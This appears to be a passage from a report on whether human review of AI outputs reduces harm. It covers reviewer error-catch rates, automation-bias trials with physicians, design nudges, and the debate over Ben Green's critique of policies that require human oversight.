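Under the expected-harm model from the start of the report, review helps if *pdS* > (1 − *p*)*fT*. Here *d* is the share of AI errors on which the reviewer ends up right, and *f* is the share of correct AI outputs on which the reviewer ends up wrong. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, *S* and *T* cancel out, and review reduces mistakes only if the AI's error rate is high enough:

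*p* > *f* / (*d* + *f*).

| Reviewers | *d* | *f* | AI error rate above which review helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 43% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% |
| Clinicians diagnosing autism | 40.0% | 37.5% | 48% |
| Physicians using CORA | 33.7% | 10.4% | 24% |

CORA was wrong 12.5% of the time. Review by these physicians would have lowered expected harm only if CORA had been wrong more than about twice as often. With *S* = *T* = 1, their review raises the expected harm per decision from 0.125 to 0.174.

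At these rates, review reduces expected harm only if an uncaught AI error does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a wrongful override. Suppose the AI's typical error is to call a melanoma harmless, the reviewer's is to send a harmless mole for biopsy, and the first does 20 times as much harm as the second (*S* = 20, *T* = 1). Review then cuts expected harm from 2.5 to about 1.75. This assumes that physicians would catch missed melanomas as often as they caught CORA's errors in general, which the study did not test.

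Human review is harder to justify when the AI is more accurate. The physicians saw answers from Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model. When CORA ran on GPT-5, it answered 93.0% of the larger question set correctly. If *d* and *f* stayed the same at that 7% error rate, review would help only if an uncaught error did at least about four times as much harm as a wrongful override.

These figures are a reason not to assume that a physician's approval makes an accurate AI safer. The same people made far more mistakes without AI, so the figures don't count against giving it to physicians.

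### Design changes with measured effects

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and their diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other half's. If the errors affected only those three cases, the average loss on them was about 28 points. The training did not stop the errors from lowering scores, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the effect.

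*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) then tested a remedy on 72 physicians trained in AI. Three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with an accuracy score derived from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial doesn't separate missed errors from correct advice that physicians wrongly overrode. A warning light is also less useful when one answer in a hundred is wrong than when half are, because a larger share of the warnings are false alarms.

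Physicians were more likely to accept CORA's answer when they thought a citation supported it, whether the answer was right or wrong. When CORA was right and the physician wrong, physicians switched to the right answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician right, physicians kept their own answer 35% of the time if they thought a citation supported CORA, and 92% otherwise. The second comparison rests on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

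One possible rule for overrides is to keep CORA's answer whenever the physician thinks a citation supports it, and let the physician decide the rest. Based on the published counts from the same data, this rule would have left between 102 and 108 wrong answers instead of 128, though CORA alone gave only 92. A deployer would have to test the rule on new cases, since physicians might judge citations differently if their judgment determined who decides.

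Explanations have worked less well. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. The hiring and lending professionals saw how the AI graded each characteristic, including gender, and still followed the biased AI.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Having reviewers commit to an answer beforehand should therefore help them stay independent, but the physicians who used CORA did this and still missed most of its errors. It also takes longer, so a deployer may want to reserve it for cases where an independent opinion is worth the time.

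Changing the AI can work better than trying to change how people review its output. In the hiring and lending experiment, removing gender from the AI's inputs had a clearer effect on gender bias than warning people about it.

### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that an official can override the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green found that they all depend on the official being able to tell when the algorithm is wrong, which people mostly can't do, according to earlier evidence of this kind.

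In Green's view, such a policy can be worse than useless. An agency may adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm because a human safeguard seems to make it acceptable. When the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who failed to intervene, even if that official had no realistic chance of catching the error. Nobody has to ask whether the algorithm was suitable.

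Green proposes moving the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Under Canada's rules, by contrast, an agency can meet the human-decision requirement by assigning an officer, without first measuring how many errors officers catch.

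Green's proposal could keep a useful system out of service if the agency only counts missed errors. If a regulator had blocked CORA because physicians catch only a third of its errors, physicians would have kept answering 29% of the questions wrongly instead of 17%. Under the proposal, the agency could avoid this by also comparing the new arrangement with the existing one. A good test would compare people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. It would cost money, so a small agency might need to share results with others that use the same system for the same task.

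### The reply that oversight can work by design

Other researchers accept much of Green's evidence but blame bad arrangements rather than oversight itself. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue that effective overseers need the power to change what the system does, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. Gaube and colleagues build on these conditions in their own preconditions for monitoring and intervening.

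The conditions help explain the failures in the experiments. The hiring and lending professionals had full power to decide, and the researchers had told them about the AI's bias. But their intentions did not fit the task of preventing discrimination, because they earned money for picking high performers, not for treating applicants fairly, and many had their own preferences about nationality and gender. The physicians using CORA had good reason to want the right answer but often lacked the knowledge to recognise a wrong one, and a citation on the right topic could make the error harder to spot.

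Gaube and colleagues also argue that reviewing single outputs is only part of oversight. A developer who monitors many decisions together can notice a pattern of discrimination that no reviewer could see in a single pair of applicants. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems of many interacting agents, and that poorly arranged oversight can make people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

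This reply explains persuasively what oversight needs, but there is less evidence that meeting the conditions is enough. When Gaube and colleagues tried the template on a hiring system, they found unclear responsibilities, but they did not measure whether overseers then caught more errors. People may also explain every failure afterwards by finding a missing condition. To avoid this, a deployer should state in advance how it will check each condition and what share of errors it expects overseers to catch as a result.

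Green's proposal and the design-based reply are therefore compatible. Designers can use the conditions to decide what to build, then test before deployment whether it works. The two differ on what a legislature should do while that evidence is missing. Green would not let the agency rely on human oversight to justify the system, whereas a law that requires good design can let the agency start using the system and improve the oversight later. Requiring evidence first, as Green does, is safer for decisions that can ruin someone's life.

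### Rare errors and long shifts

Laboratory studies need many errors because researchers can't measure how often people catch errors that almost never occur. The suggested mammogram ratings were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and ChatGPT's altered recommendations were wrong in three of six. Suppose a real system errs once in 500 cases and a hospital wants to measure *d*, the share of errors its reviewers catch, to within ten percentage points. It would need about 96 errors, which would take about 48,000 cases, or 1,600 hours of review at two minutes per case.

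The sessions in these experiments were also short. The 16 dermatology questions took an estimated 20 to 30 minutes, and the physicians in the first ChatGPT trial had 75 minutes for six cases. Neither resembles the seventh hour of a night shift after weeks without an AI error. Research on vigilance suggests that *d* would be lower on such a shift, as it was later in the Claude Code testers' sessions. But *f* might also fall, because people who have learned to trust an AI override it less. These changes have opposite effects on the value of review, so it isn't possible to tell from the laboratory figures whether a reviewer on that shift helps.

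Reviewers at work can also have advantages over participants in experiments. A doctor can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and has more reason to be careful than someone answering a quiz. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and those of doctors who did not. This is evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but the trial did not test whether they caught its errors.

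Outside the laboratory, it may be impossible to say which answers were errors. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that judging whether a reviewer was biased requires knowing the right outcome. A biopsy can settle many skin diagnoses, but people can disagree about what makes a hiring decision fair, and their standards can change. For such decisions, a deployer can measure how often its reviewers disagree with the AI, but it needs an agreed standard before it can count any disagreement as a caught error.
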